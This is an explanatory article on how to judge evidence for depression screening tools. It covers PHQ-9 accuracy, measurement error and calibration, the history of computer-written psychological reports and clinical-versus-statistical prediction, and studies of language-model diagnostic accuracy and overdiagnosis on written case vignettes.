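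A negative result is more reliable when depression is uncommon. In the 10% example, 780 people screen negative, of whom 15 have major depression, so a negative result is right 98% of the time. This makes the PHQ-9 useful for deciding who doesn't need a longer assessment. Negeri and colleagues found that specificity rose to 0.89 among people with no existing diagnosis or treatment, the group that screening is meant for. At that specificity, the positive predictive value in the 10% example would be about 46%.

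The same arithmetic explains why researchers overestimate how common depression is when they count everyone who scores 10 or more. In the 10% example, the form flags 220 people, which would make depression look more than twice as common as it is. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2020), in *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence*, found the same problem in real data from 44 studies. Prevalence was 24.6% based on the PHQ-9 and 12.1% based on clinical interviews with the same people.

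A higher cut-off doesn't solve the problem. A cut-off of 14 came closest on average, but Levis and colleagues calculated that in a new study it could still be wrong by about 14 percentage points in either direction. Even when the totals are close, the questionnaire and the interview may identify different people. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* reports a German survey of 4,483 adults. The PHQ-9 algorithm found depression in 2.7% of them and a structured interview found it in 3.9%, but both methods found it in only 1.5%.

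### Whether everyone takes the same test

The PHQ-9 is far from perfect, but researchers know a lot about its errors, partly because everyone reads the same nine items and chooses from the same four answers.

AI tools differ in how much they vary the questions. Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models*, used a version of ChatGPT that asked ten set questions based on the Beck Depression Inventory Fast Screen, a seven-item questionnaire, and converted people's free-text answers into the questionnaire's usual scores of 0 to 3. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) describes a voice chatbot that talks freely with the user for up to 20 turns, then goes through the PHQ-9, asking for clarification when an answer is ambiguous. The GPT-4 interviewer that Sikström and colleagues built makes up its follow-up questions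 as it goes.

The more a tool departs from the original questionnaire, the less its developer can rely on the questionnaire's evidence. Under the Standards, a test altered enough to change what it measures needs its own evidence. HopeBot's PHQ-9 scores agreed closely with those from the ordinary form, but only 45% of people got the same score on both. Everyone completed the form first, so some may have remembered their answers, which would inflate the agreement.

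Cut-offs and norms don't automatically carry over from a questionnaire to an AI tool either. Norms are the scores that people in a known population usually get. In the original PHQ-9 interviews, the average score was 3.3 for people with no depressive disorder and 17.1 for people with major depression, which helps a clinician interpret a 14. Interpreting an AI score requires similar figures from people who used that tool. The usual cut-off for the Beck questionnaire is 4, but Jin and colleagues found that 3 worked best for the ChatGPT version. In the same group, the best cut-off for the PHQ-9 was 5 rather than the usual 10, probably in part because the researchers had left out people with severe depression. They also chose each cut-off and measured its accuracy on the same 115 people, which tends to overstate accuracy.

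### Measurement error and repeatability

When Kroenke and colleagues compared the PHQ-9 scores from the clinic with answers to the same questions by telephone, the correlation was 0.84. This is good for a short questionnaire, but it leaves a fair amount of uncertainty about any one person. The averages and spreads in their paper imply a standard deviation of about 5.8 points across all patients, which gives the typical error in a single score:

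standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability) = 5.8 × √(1 − 0.84) ≈ 2.3 points

For a patient who scores 12, the 95% range is therefore roughly 7.5 to 16.5, or mild to moderately severe depression. A change between two scores has a larger error, about 6.4 points either way. The paralegal's rise from 5 to 14 on the PHQ-9 between visits was more than chance would normally explain, but a three-point change could easily be noise. These errors also matter beyond the individual patient because the US National Quality Forum recommends the PHQ-9 for measuring clinical outcomes and performance, according to *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*.

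An AI output has extra sources of error. A language model may score the same transcript differently on two runs, or generate different questions in a second interview and so get different answers. Developers can measure the first problem by scoring saved transcripts many times, and the second by interviewing the same people again a few days later. Jin and colleagues describe their scoring step as deterministic and rule-based, which is true of adding up nine ticked boxes. But the model also has to classify someone's paragraph as meaning "I blame myself more than before" or "I blame myself for my faults", and developers would need repeated runs to measure how consistently it does so.

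The tool can also change after its developers have tested it. Jin and colleagues set up their chatbot in June 2024 and collected data until January 2025. Over a period that long, the company that runs a model can update it even if the researchers change nothing. Evidence for a discontinued model is of limited use to a clinic that runs its successor, so a clinic that buys an AI interview should find out which model and prompt the accuracy figures describe, and whether anyone has rerun the tests since the last update.

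### Equal performance across groups

The PHQ-9's accuracy varies somewhat between groups. Negeri and colleagues found that specificity was typically about 3 percentage points higher for men than for women and 5 points higher for people aged 60 or over than for younger people. These differences were too small to justify separate cut-offs. The study had too little data to compare languages or individual medical conditions. According to the PHQ manual, researchers have tested few of the translations against an independent psychiatric interview.

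AI outputs need the same comparisons and can go wrong in more ways. The output of a model that works from free text may reflect a person's education, dialect or fluency instead of their mood. The Standards describe a similar problem with human graders, whose marks for an essay's content should not depend on the handwriting. Testing HopeBot on its volunteers would not have revealed much of this problem, since 89% of them had a degree and 64% regularly used language models.

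Testing whether a tool performs equally well across groups requires many people in each group. If a tool flags 17 of the 20 people with depression in one group, its measured sensitivity is 85%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 62% to 97%. With 170 out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 79% to 89%. A developer who reports "no significant difference" between small groups may have tested too few people to detect one.

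### When the output is a likelihood

A PHQ-9 score of 14 is a count of symptoms, weighted by how often they occur. An output such as "70% likely to have major depression" is a much stronger claim. That probability is calibrated if about 70 of every 100 people who receive it have the disorder. High sensitivity and specificity don't guarantee calibration. A tool that gave 60% to everyone with depression and 55% to everyone else would separate the two groups perfectly, but its probabilities would be badly wrong.

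Researchers check calibration by comparing a tool's stated likelihoods with the diagnoses of a new group of people. Jin and colleagues report a "calibration intercept" of −4.741 and a "calibration slope" of 1.376, but these are just the two numbers in the equation they fitted to convert a chatbot score into a probability:

log-odds of depression = 1.376 × score − 4.741

According to the equation, someone with a score of 4 has a 68% chance of depression. Readers can't tell from the two numbers whether 68% is right, because the numbers only show how the researchers calculated it.

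A likelihood that is well calibrated in one setting can be wrong in another. About 24% of the people in this study had depression. If only 10% did, and the score separated people just as well, the same score of 4 would mean about a 43% chance of depression. A developer therefore has to check calibration in the kind of clinic where people will use the tool, and adjust for how common the disorder is there. The 50% cut-off that Sikström and colleagues used means "more likely than not" only if their model's likelihoods are calibrated.

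### Models that learn from questionnaires

Many developers train models to predict questionnaire scores because these are much cheaper to collect than clinical interviews. In *Deep learning for detecting depression in individuals with and without alexithymia*, Lam, Xian and colleagues (2026) criticise this practice, arguing that self-report scales are not accurate for everyone.

If a model predicted perfectly whether someone would score 10 or more on the PHQ-9, its developer could truthfully report 100% agreement with the questionnaire. But its sensitivity and specificity against a clinician's interview would still be only 0.85. In the example with 10% prevalence, 135 of the 220 people it flagged would not have major depression.

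An imperfect model usually does worse, because it adds its own errors to the questionnaire's. The Kintsugi voice tool, for example, has 71% sensitivity and 74% specificity against the PHQ-9. If its errors are unrelated to whether the person really has depression, its sensitivity against a clinical interview would be 0.85 × 0.71 + 0.15 × 0.26, or about 64%. Its specificity would likewise be about 67%. At 10% prevalence, only about 18% of the people it flagged would have major depression.

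That assumption could be too pessimistic. Someone's voice might contain signs of depression that the questionnaire misses, and training on thousands of people can average out random errors, such as a careless tick. Systematic errors are harder to remove. If people with a physical illness often get high scores because they are tired, a model trained on those scores will learn to flag tired people. Researchers also can't find out that a model is better than the questionnaire while they use the questionnaire as the reference standard, because they count every disagreement as the model's mistake.

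Under the Standards, researchers should report the quality of whatever they compare a test with. A careful clinical interview is a better comparison for a diagnostic claim than a PHQ-9 score, but the low agreement between clinicians on major depression means that interviews have errors too.

### An AI interview is still self-report

An AI interview can resemble a clinical interview, but it relies entirely on what the person reports unless someone supplies records, test results or a relative's account. Its questions can cover past mania or medication, an advantage over the PHQ-9, which covers neither. But a person can't report an undiagnosed thyroid problem, however well the question is worded.

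Tools that work from text also miss what an interviewer would see. In the study by Lam and colleagues, a psychiatrist rated patients on the 17-item Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, using their answers for 14 items and observation for the other three. A transcript doesn't include those observations. As a substitute for observation, the PHQ-9 has patients report whether others could have noticed them moving slowly or restlessly, so they have to guess what an observer saw.

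People may also hide symptoms, especially when their answers could affect a job or a custody case, and their low scores then look the same as healthy people's. A chatbot might get franker answers because it seems less judgemental, or more guarded ones because people worry about who will read the transcript. Of the 75 HopeBot users who compared the two methods, 71% trusted the chatbot more. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they were more honest with it. Researchers could test that only with information from another source.

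Poor insight is a different problem, because the person answers sincerely. Someone in a manic episode may feel wonderful and deny that anything is wrong. Asking more questions may just produce the same account, but a relative could mention that the person has hardly slept for a week and has emptied their savings.

People with alexithymia have difficulty recognising and describing their own feelings. Lam and colleagues estimate that 9–10% of the population has it. Their study in Hong Kong compared language models with the depression part of a short questionnaire, the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, in 194 patients with a history of major depression and 105 other people. It measured accuracy by the "area under the curve", the chance that a randomly chosen person with depression gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

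The questionnaire's figure was 0.79 overall but only 0.35 among people with alexithymia, which is worse than guessing. The eight language models scored between 0.79 and 0.96 in that group. The comparison favored the models, because they read transcripts of the same Hamilton interviews that the psychiatrist had used to decide who was depressed, so they only had to reproduce the psychiatrist's rating. The group was also small, with 50 people, only 15 of whom were not currently depressed. The study suggests that people who struggle with a questionnaire can reveal more to a skilled interviewer. It didn't test whether a chatbot could conduct that interview, because a psychiatrist asked all the questions.

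### The case for conversation

The best argument for AI interviews is that fixed items discard useful information. Jin and colleagues point out that when someone asks whether we are satisfied with something, we tend to say something like "mostly, but…" rather than give a number. A rating scale records the number but not the qualification, how the person understood the question, or what was going on in their life.

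Several PHQ-9 items show the problem because they combine opposite symptoms. Someone who sleeps four hours a night and someone who sleeps fourteen can tick the same box, as can a parent kept awake by a newborn. A follow-up question would quickly distinguish these people. PRIME-MD had follow-up questions, and the developers dropped them only because clinicians were short of time. An AI interview could bring them back without taking much of clinicians' time, but it would lack a clinician's judgement about the answers.

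There is some evidence that free text contains information about mental health. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work in which computer scores of people's open-ended answers closely matched standard scales, and another study that used interviews with 9/11 responders to predict later symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. The second finding is more relevant here because matching a scale shows that free text can replace the scale, but researchers have to predict something the scale misses to show that free text captures more. Jin and colleagues' own chatbot agreed with psychiatrists' diagnoses more often than the PHQ-9 did, in a small sample without severe cases.

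Conversational screening also has drawbacks. HopeBot's sessions took about 25 minutes, while the PHQ-9 has only nine boxes to tick. Longer answers also contain more irrelevant material that can affect a model's output. A tool can also discard most of the detail it collects. Jin and colleagues' chatbot reduced everything people wrote to seven scores between 0 and 3, so a clinician who received only the total would know no more about the patient's circumstances than after an ordinary questionnaire. If the tool also passes on the patient's own words, the clinician can use them to check the score.

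### The evidence each claim needs

To support the same claim, a questionnaire score and an AI output need the same basic evidence. The AI output also needs evidence that its results stay consistent across repeated runs, prompts and model versions.

Claims about treatment need the most evidence, and even the PHQ-9 has little of it. The PHQ manual's table of "proposed treatment actions" recommends starting medication immediately at scores of 20 or more. But a clinician would first have to check for bipolar disorder, which needs different treatment. Negeri and colleagues knew of only one randomized trial comparing depression screening with no screening that used the PHQ-9 or its eight-item version. It found no benefit, but could easily have missed one because fewer than 40 people in each intervention group had screened positive.

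| Claim | Example | Evidence it requires | How the PHQ-9 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom severity | "Your symptoms are moderate" | Scores that rise with distress and impairment; known measurement error; norms for the people tested | Well supported, with an error of several points for one person |
| Screening result | "You should have a full assessment" | Sensitivity and specificity against clinical interviews, at a cut-off chosen in advance, in the group to be screened | Well supported at 10 or more, but many false positives where depression is uncommon |
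| Likely disorder | "You have a 70% chance of major depression" | All the evidence for a screening result, plus calibration in a similar clinic and comparison with other disorders that could explain the symptoms | The score gives no likelihood; a clinician can estimate one from local prevalence |
| Diagnosis | "You have major depressive disorder" | A full assessment of this person, including impairment, past mania, physical illness, substances and bereavement | Provisional only; a clinician must complete the assessment |
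| Treatment need | "You should start an antidepressant" | A diagnosis, the person's history and preferences, and trials showing that people like them benefit | Weak support from the score alone |

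## The older dispute over computer-written reports and statistical prediction

Robert Spitzer, one of the developers of the PHQ-9, published a computer program for psychiatric diagnosis in 1968, more than thirty years before the questionnaire's validation study. Other programs were already producing reports on personality tests. By the 1980s psychologists were arguing over whether a clinician had to check such output, and people now make many of the same arguments about language models.

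### Programs that interpreted the MMPI

The first of these programs interpreted the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire of several hundred true-or-false items scored on scales such as depression and paranoia. *Assessment of Validity In Computer-Based Test Interpretations* (Moreland, 1991) traces them to a group at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota that started work in the late 1950s. Patients marked their answers on cards, which a scanner read into a computer. The computer scored the test and printed statements from a library of 62. A high score on a single scale triggered most of these statements. *Computer Applications in Psychiatry* (Spitzer and Endicott, 1975) reports that the clinic used the results mainly to screen medical patients, who typically got about a dozen statements each.

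Raymond Fowler, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, wrote a program that imitated a colleague's full report. The program described the patient's traits and symptoms in continuous prose, then listed the scores and any answers that might worry a clinician. Roche Laboratories began selling the reports by mail in 1965. Over the next 17 years, about a quarter of eligible American psychiatrists and psychologists used the service.

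Programs chose their statements in one of two ways. Actuarial programs relied on counts. For example, one program for the Personality Inventory for Children drew on information that parents, teachers and clinicians gave about 431 children. Temper tantrums were a problem for 18% of the children with the lowest scores on the delinquency scale and 69% of those with the highest. The program mentions tantrums only when the score is 100 or more. At that level the statement is true of about two-thirds of children, so a user knows roughly how often the statement will be wrong.

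Psychologists tried to do the same for the MMPI, but their rules were so specific that most patients' results fitted no category. Fowler proposed using an "automated clinician" until something better was available. An expert decides which statement goes with which scores, using research where it exists and otherwise relying on experience. Most commercial programs worked this way, so their statements had no known error rate.

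### DIAGNO, a decision tree for diagnosis

Spitzer and Jean Endicott's program, DIAGNO, produced a diagnosis instead of a description. A clinician examined the patient and rated symptoms such as delusions, guilt and agitation on numerical scales. The program then applied a series of true-or-false tests to those ratings, and each result ruled out some diagnoses and determined the next test.

Spitzer and Endicott print part of the first version. One question tests for psychosis, for instance by checking whether the rating for delusions and hallucinations is above 2. If so, the next question tests for psychotic depression, using the patient's age and ratings for depression, guilt, elation and disorganised speech. Among patients who meet that test, a woman over 45 or a man over 55 who has never been in hospital for a psychiatric illness is diagnosed with an "involutional reaction", and anyone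 else with a "psychotic depressive reaction".

The appeal of this method was consistency. Two psychiatrists can agree on all of a patient's symptoms and still choose different diagnoses. Spitzer pointed out that a program eliminates this source of disagreement because it always reaches the same diagnosis from the same data. It can't remove disagreement over the symptoms themselves, since clinicians still supply the ratings. Psychiatrists also later dropped "involutional reaction" as a separate diagnosis, even though the program applied it consistently.

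The program did about as well as the clinicians available for comparison. *DIAGNO II* reports that, in a test on 100 patients, the second version agreed with clinicians as well as clinicians agreed with each other. *Can the Computer Assist Clinicians in Psychiatric Diagnosis?* compares the third version, which could assign 79 diagnoses, with a therapist and the paper's senior author on another 100 patients. The computer and the therapist agreed in 65 cases, and the senior author agreed with both in 56 of those. In the other nine, the senior author disagreed with the diagnosis they shared, so a reviewer's agreement with a program doesn't establish that the diagnosis is correct.

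Spitzer and Endicott also cite a comparison between the decision tree and two statistical methods trained on patients with known diagnoses. All three agreed with clinicians about equally well on patients similar to those in the training sample, but the decision tree did better on patients from a new population. The statistical methods had partly fitted the peculiarities of the training sample, which is also a risk for models trained on data today.

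### How clinicians judged the reports

Researchers usually tested the MMPI programs by asking clinicians whether a report fitted their patient, and the results were favorable. In Veterans Administration hospitals, for example, 72% of users rated Fowler's reports as equal to or better than the usual clinical ones.

Moreland, who worked for a company that sold such reports, explains that these ratings are weak evidence because a report can seem accurate by saying things that are true of most patients. He and a colleague tested this by giving eight clinicians 86 pairs of reports. One report in each pair was based on the patient's own MMPI scores and the other on a similar but different set of scores. The clinicians didn't know which was which.

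| Section of the report | Rated accurate: patient's own scores | Rated accurate: different scores |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of the answers | 90% | 79% |
| Symptoms | 74% | 43% |
| Personal relationships | 80% | 61% |
| Stability of behaviour | 90% | 75% |
| Diagnosis | 82% | 48% |
| Treatment | 76% | 53% |

The clinicians could tell the difference, best for symptoms and diagnosis, but they accepted almost half of the diagnostic sections written from the wrong scores. Some of those sections were probably right by luck, because the two sets of scores were similar. Still, if clinicians approve 82% of a tool's diagnoses, much of that approval may depend little on the individual patient.

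Style also affects ratings. In a 1974 dissertation that Moreland discusses, clinicians preferred the reports of two commercial services to those of a third, complaining about the third's awkward English. When other raters turned the reports into specific claims about the patients and compared these with ratings from people who knew the cases, the third service's claims matched best. The study used only three patients' tests, too few to show which service was best, but it gives a reason to be careful with language models, which write fluently whether or not they are right.

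Comparing reports with independent facts was harder. One study checked a version of the Mayo program against the hospital records of 100 military psychiatric patients and found that 62% of the positive findings it examined were false. That figure may be too high, because hospital staff often leave symptoms out of their notes. Moreland's own study found an average correlation of only 0.36 between what readers concluded from the reports and what clinicians had observed. The readers also disagreed with each other about what the reports meant, which would have lowered the correlation.

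### The exchange of 1986

Joseph Matarazzo, a psychologist in Oregon, warned in a 1983 editorial in *Science* that computer-written reports could fall into the hands of unqualified users. He set out the objection at length in *Computerized Clinical Psychological Test Interpretations* (1986). He thought the reports had considerable potential and might one day describe a person validly without a clinician's help. Until research showed that they could, he wanted trained clinicians to use them only as tools, and he wanted nobody to treat them as a substitute for professional training.

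His subtitle called the reports "Unvalidated Plus All Mean and No Sigma", sigma being the statistical symbol for spread. A report describes the typical person with a given set of scores but not how much people with those scores differ, so readers may assume the average description fits the person tested.

Fowler and James Butcher, who had also developed an MMPI program, replied in the same journal that year with "All Sigma and No Meaning". Fowler had made the basic case for the programs in 1969, arguing that the psychologist who writes the rules usually knows the test better than the average user does, and that a computer can store more research than anyone can remember and apply it without getting tired. The defenders could add that ordinary psychologists' interpretations weren't very accurate either, and Moreland considered them too poor to use as the standard for judging a program.

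The two sides disagreed less than the titles suggest. Roche already sold Fowler's reports to psychologists and psychiatrists, so the dispute was mainly about whether the evidence was good enough and whether a busy professional would treat the report as one opinion among several.

The American Psychological Association published its *Guidelines for Computer-Based Tests and Interpretations* in the same year. Green recalls in *Guidelines for Computer Testing* that members had been calling several times a week with questions and complaints. He thought Matarazzo's editorial had gone a little too far, since having a computer administer a test caused much less concern than having it interpret one. In its guidelines, the association told professionals to use computer-generated interpretations "only in conjunction with professional judgment" and to judge the validity of each report for the person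 tested. It also asked developers to distinguish statements based on research from those based on expert opinion, which would have helped reviewers see which statements to check most closely.

### The case for trusting the formula

Another group of psychologists thought professional judgement was the weaker part of the process. In 1954 Paul Meehl, of the University of Minnesota, reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of a statistical rule. The rule did as well or better in almost all of them.

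In an early psychiatric example, Wittman built a scale in 1941 to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock treatment. The scale used 30 items from patients' histories and examinations, which Wittman weighted by judgement based on earlier studies. Grove and Meehl (1996) reprint the results in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The scale put about 81% of the 343 patients in the right outcome category, and the psychiatrists about 45%. Many of the items were themselves psychiatrists' impressions, so the scale's advantage came from how it combined them.

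Grove and Meehl also describe a much larger comparison of 136 studies. They included only studies in which both methods predicted the same cases and the formula never had information that the clinician lacked. They counted one method as better if the difference was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The formula did better in 64 studies, the clinician did better in 8, and the two were roughly tied in the other 64. The eight studies in which the clinician did better had nothing obvious in common. The clinicians' training and experience made little difference.

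The full report of that work, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, which gives reason to doubt that a reviewer's impression of the patient will correct a poor report. In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues looked only at mental health practitioners and found 67 studies. In the most rigorous set of comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate.

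This is the strongest argument against mandatory review. If a rule is more accurate than the clinician who reviews it, letting the clinician overrule it will tend to add errors. Even when the two are equally accurate, the rule is usually cheaper. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

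The evidence applies better to some tasks than others. Many of the studies predicted outcomes that anyone could check later, such as college grades or whether a prisoner broke parole. A psychiatric diagnosis can't be checked this way, so researchers usually judge it against another clinician's opinion, which creates the same problem as judging a model against a questionnaire. The results are also less one-sided in general medicine, where the limited studies show that diagnostic rules have rarely beaten doctors' judgement. Much of the difference between the two probably reflects how readily each classifies someone as ill.

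### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for letting clinicians overrule a formula. If a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and we then learn that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast, anyone would ignore the formula. Clinicians often feel that they know something similar about a patient that the formula doesn't include, such as a recent bereavement or a new drug.

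Grove and Meehl accept the broken-leg example but doubt that it justifies overriding the rule often. For a yes-or-no prediction, the clinician and the rule are equally accurate when they agree, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were right in most of those cases, they would be more accurate overall, and the studies show that they generally aren't. Clinicians remember correcting the rule's mistakes but forget introducing their own. A broken leg is also an unusually good reason to override the rule, because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows what it prevents. The circumstances that clinicians cite are usually less certain, and so are their effects.

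Grove and Meehl distinguish deliberate overrides of a statistical rule from the many disagreements that arise because people weigh the same facts inconsistently. This distinction matters for how a service should organise review. As an invented example, suppose a clinician and a rule disagree about 20 patients in 100. In 4 of them the clinician has noticed something special and is right 3 times. In the other 16 the clinician has just weighed the facts differently and is right 6 times. The clinician is then right in 9 of the 20 and the rule in 11, but a clinician who followed the rule except in those 4 cases would be right in 13. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested whether overriding the rule only in such cases improves accuracy, though they thought clinicians might do well to override rarely and only for clear reasons.

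The comparative studies suggest that when people override a rule, they are wrong at least about half the time, though the studies did not measure deliberate overrides separately. They mostly compared clinicians working alone with rules working alone, so they do not show what happens when a clinician sees the rule's output before deciding. More recent experiments have examined this. Confidence is a poor guide to when to override. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* pooled 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found only a small relationship between how sure they were and how often they were right.

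### When reviewers disagree with each other

Review also assumes that the reviewer has a reasonably stable opinion to compare with the output. In the DSM-5 field trials, two clinicians agreed even less about generalised anxiety disorder (a kappa of 0.20) than about major depression (0.28), and far less than about post-traumatic stress disorder (0.67). It is easier to see what these figures mean as a probability. If two clinicians each diagnose a disorder in a share *p* of patients, then the chance that the second will make the diagnosis in a patient whom the first has diagnosed is:

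*p* + kappa × (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 20%, the chance that a second clinician makes the same diagnosis is 74% for post-traumatic stress disorder, 42% for depression and 36% for generalised anxiety. If an AI tool exactly reproduced one competent clinician's generalised anxiety diagnoses, a second clinician who assessed the same patients independently would reject nearly two-thirds of them. Whether a diagnosis from the tool was accepted could therefore depend largely on which clinician reviewed it.

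In practice reviewers would reject fewer diagnoses, because they see the model's output before deciding. That makes the records look more consistent, but some of the extra agreement may come from automation bias. The figures are also no reason to trust a model more than a clinician, particularly if its developers trained or tested it on clinicians' diagnoses. They suggest using review differently for different disorders, because a second opinion on generalised anxiety is less useful than one on post-traumatic stress disorder unless the clinicians first agree on how to apply the criteria.

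### What carries over to language models

A company can't cite Meehl's results as evidence for its chatbot. Grove and Meehl counted a method as mechanical only if its predictions were exactly reproducible, and a language model may give different answers to the same transcript. Even a perfectly repeatable program may have no statistical basis, and they warned that a computer-printed interpretation "is not de facto a statistical prediction procedure". Researchers had also tested the formulas in their studies against known outcomes. An AI tool has that kind of evidence only if someone has tested that version of it.

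Fowler's automated clinician is a closer comparison, though a language model is harder to inspect. A reviewer who doubted a DIAGNO diagnosis could follow the questions one by one and find the rating that determined it. A language model can also generate an explanation of its diagnosis, but that text may not describe how the model reached it.

There is also less reason to expect an AI model's accuracy to hold up in a new clinic. Grove and Meehl argued that simple formulas stay accurate in new settings because even crude weights give nearly the same predictions as the best ones. Moreland was less optimistic about MMPI rules, which lost accuracy where patients' backgrounds or rates of illness differed. Grove and Meehl's argument does not apply to a system with billions of weights that also chooses what to ask.

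Language models change the broken-leg argument more than the others. A formula ignores any fact not built into it, whereas a language model can take account of a bereavement or a new prescription if the patient mentions it. Clinicians therefore lose some of their old advantage, but they keep it for facts that never come up in the conversation, such as a thyroid result or a relative's account of a manic episode. Reviewers should probably spend their limited time on those facts.

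Developers could also make their tools more like those Meehl defended. A model could conduct the interview and rate each symptom, and a fixed, published rule could turn the ratings into a result. The chatbot that Jin and colleagues built on the Beck questionnaire works roughly like this. With this design, a reviewer could check the ratings against the patient's words, and researchers could test the rule separately. The model's ratings would still need testing, as clinicians' ratings did for DIAGNO.

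Grove and Meehl suggested that clinics that doubted whether a formula would work for their patients could check inexpensively by having a trainee or clerk tally its hits and misses over a few hundred cases. A clinic that uses an AI tool could likewise compare each clinician's override with what a fuller assessment later found. That would show whether its reviewers are catching the rare facts that justify overruling the tool.

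## Tests of AI diagnosis on written cases

Researchers often test AI diagnosis on vignettes, which are written descriptions of a patient that range from a few lines to several paragraphs. The model has to name the disorder. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a 2026 systematic review, covers 29 studies of language models for screening and diagnosis. Thirteen used vignettes, 14 used existing material such as clinical notes, and only two collected new data from people. Vignettes are inexpensive, and researchers can give the same case to every new model.

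*Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health*, a scoping review, describes GPT-3.5's performance on 100 psychiatric vignettes as exceptional. Fong, Carollo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-Based Large Language Models*, cite the same experiment but report that the model produced appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans in 61 of the 100 cases. Balan and Gumpel, in *ChatGPT Clinical Use in Mental Health Care*, reviewed 60 studies and found that ChatGPT had more trouble with complex cases. None of these figures measures how many wrong diagnoses a model lists alongside the right one.

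### Overdiagnosis under plain prompting

A team at the University of California, San Francisco also counted the wrong diagnoses. Their paper, *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026), is the source of PsyPost's figure of roughly 40% for general chatbots. The team took 93 vignettes from *DSM-5-TR Clinical Cases*, a teaching book that gives the intended diagnoses separately. They used some to refine their prompts and the rest to test GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

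With plain prompting, the researchers gave the model only a case and a request for the diagnoses. GPT-4o did best, finding 76.7% of the book's diagnoses, but only 40.4% of the diagnoses it listed were in the book. The second figure, the positive predictive value, is a share of diagnoses rather than people, because a model can give one patient several diagnoses. For every 100 diagnoses in the book, GPT-4o would find about 77 and add about 113 that were not in the book.

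A likely reason is that psychiatric disorders share symptoms. Someone with major depression often sleeps badly and worries a lot, so insomnia disorder and generalised anxiety disorder also seem to fit. A clinician has to decide which of these symptoms the depression already explains.

### How a decision tree constrains the model

As a remedy, the researchers used the decision trees in American Psychiatric Association Publishing's handbook of differential diagnosis, which has a separate tree for each of many presenting problems, such as memory loss or self-injury. They turned the branching points into yes-or-no questions. The model answered one question at a time about the vignette, such as whether a symptom had lasted long enough, instead of proposing a diagnosis itself. Each answer determined which question came next or which disorder the tree ruled out, until the end of a branch gave the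 diagnosis.

Suppose a patient has had both depression and delusions. A model given a plain prompt might list both major depression with psychotic features and schizoaffective disorder. The DSM separates them partly by whether the psychotic symptoms lasted at least two weeks without a mood episode. A decision tree makes the model answer that question, which eliminates one of the two diagnoses. DIAGNO worked much the same way, but a clinician supplied the ratings.

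According to PsyPost, the models at first confused substance use with the side effects of medical treatment and misinterpreted "ego-dystonic", a term for thoughts that feel alien to the person who has them. The researchers reworded their questions until the models handled them properly.

With the trees, GPT-4o's positive predictive value rose to 65.3% and its sensitivity fell to 70.9%. For every 100 diagnoses in the book, it would find about 71 and add about 38 wrong ones, so the trees would remove about 75 wrong diagnoses along with 6 right ones. The fall in sensitivity was not statistically significant for GPT-4o, but it was in four of Sarma and colleagues' six experiments. One wrong answer near the top of a tree can send a case down a branch that doesn't contain the right disorder.

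Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the reviewer. A clinician can cross out an extra diagnosis, but nothing in the output shows that one was missed. But the tree also lists answers that a clinician can check against the notes, which is easier than working out why a chatbot suggested five disorders.

### Whether newer models overdiagnose less

A follow-up, *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, 2026), tested four newer models on 106 cases from the same book. Two of them, o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before they answer. With plain prompting, positive predictive value ranged from 53% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 76% for o3-pro. The two sets of cases weren't identical, but o3-pro without a tree seems to have done better than GPT-4o with one.

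The study also included a simple check, in which the software took the model's diagnoses two at a time and asked the model whether the patient needed both or whether one was better explained by the other. The check could only remove diagnoses. The book gives 163 diagnoses in total.

| Model | Right, before check | Wrong, before check | Right, after check | Wrong, after check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
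| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 124 | 133 | 121 | 79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 125 | 108 | 120 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 127 | 86 | 121 | 67 |
| o3-pro | 135 | 48 | 126 | 40 |

The check removed 54 wrong diagnoses and 3 right ones from Gemini 2.5 Flash's results, but 8 wrong and 9 right ones from o3-pro's. Positive predictive value for o3-pro still rose slightly, to 78%. Human reviewers of accurate tools also risk removing about as many right diagnoses as wrong ones.

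One of the 106 cases described a person with no disorder, and every model diagnosed one anyway. This was partly because the prompt stated that the patient had "one or more" diagnoses. But people who ask a chatbot which disorder they have also assume that they have one.

Fong and colleagues tested a later model, GPT-5.1, on 46 anonymised cases of real patients, 43 of them in Italian. Two psychologists gave each answer 1 point if it matched the psychiatrist's diagnosis and half a point if it was closely related, such as brief psychotic disorder for schizophrenia. Depending on the prompt and the format of the case, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.86 to 0.95 and GPT-3.5 averaged 0.73 to 0.88. The researchers scored only the main diagnosis, so any additional wrong diagnoses would not have lowered GPT-5.1's score.

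Half points can also hide how poorly a model identifies the specific disorder, on which treatment often depends. *MentalSeek-Dx* (2026) describes a benchmark of cases from clinical settings, which psychiatrists labelled with 16 broad categories and 76 specific disorders. Models did respectably on the category, such as mood disorder, but much worse on the specific disorder.

### CapyEngine

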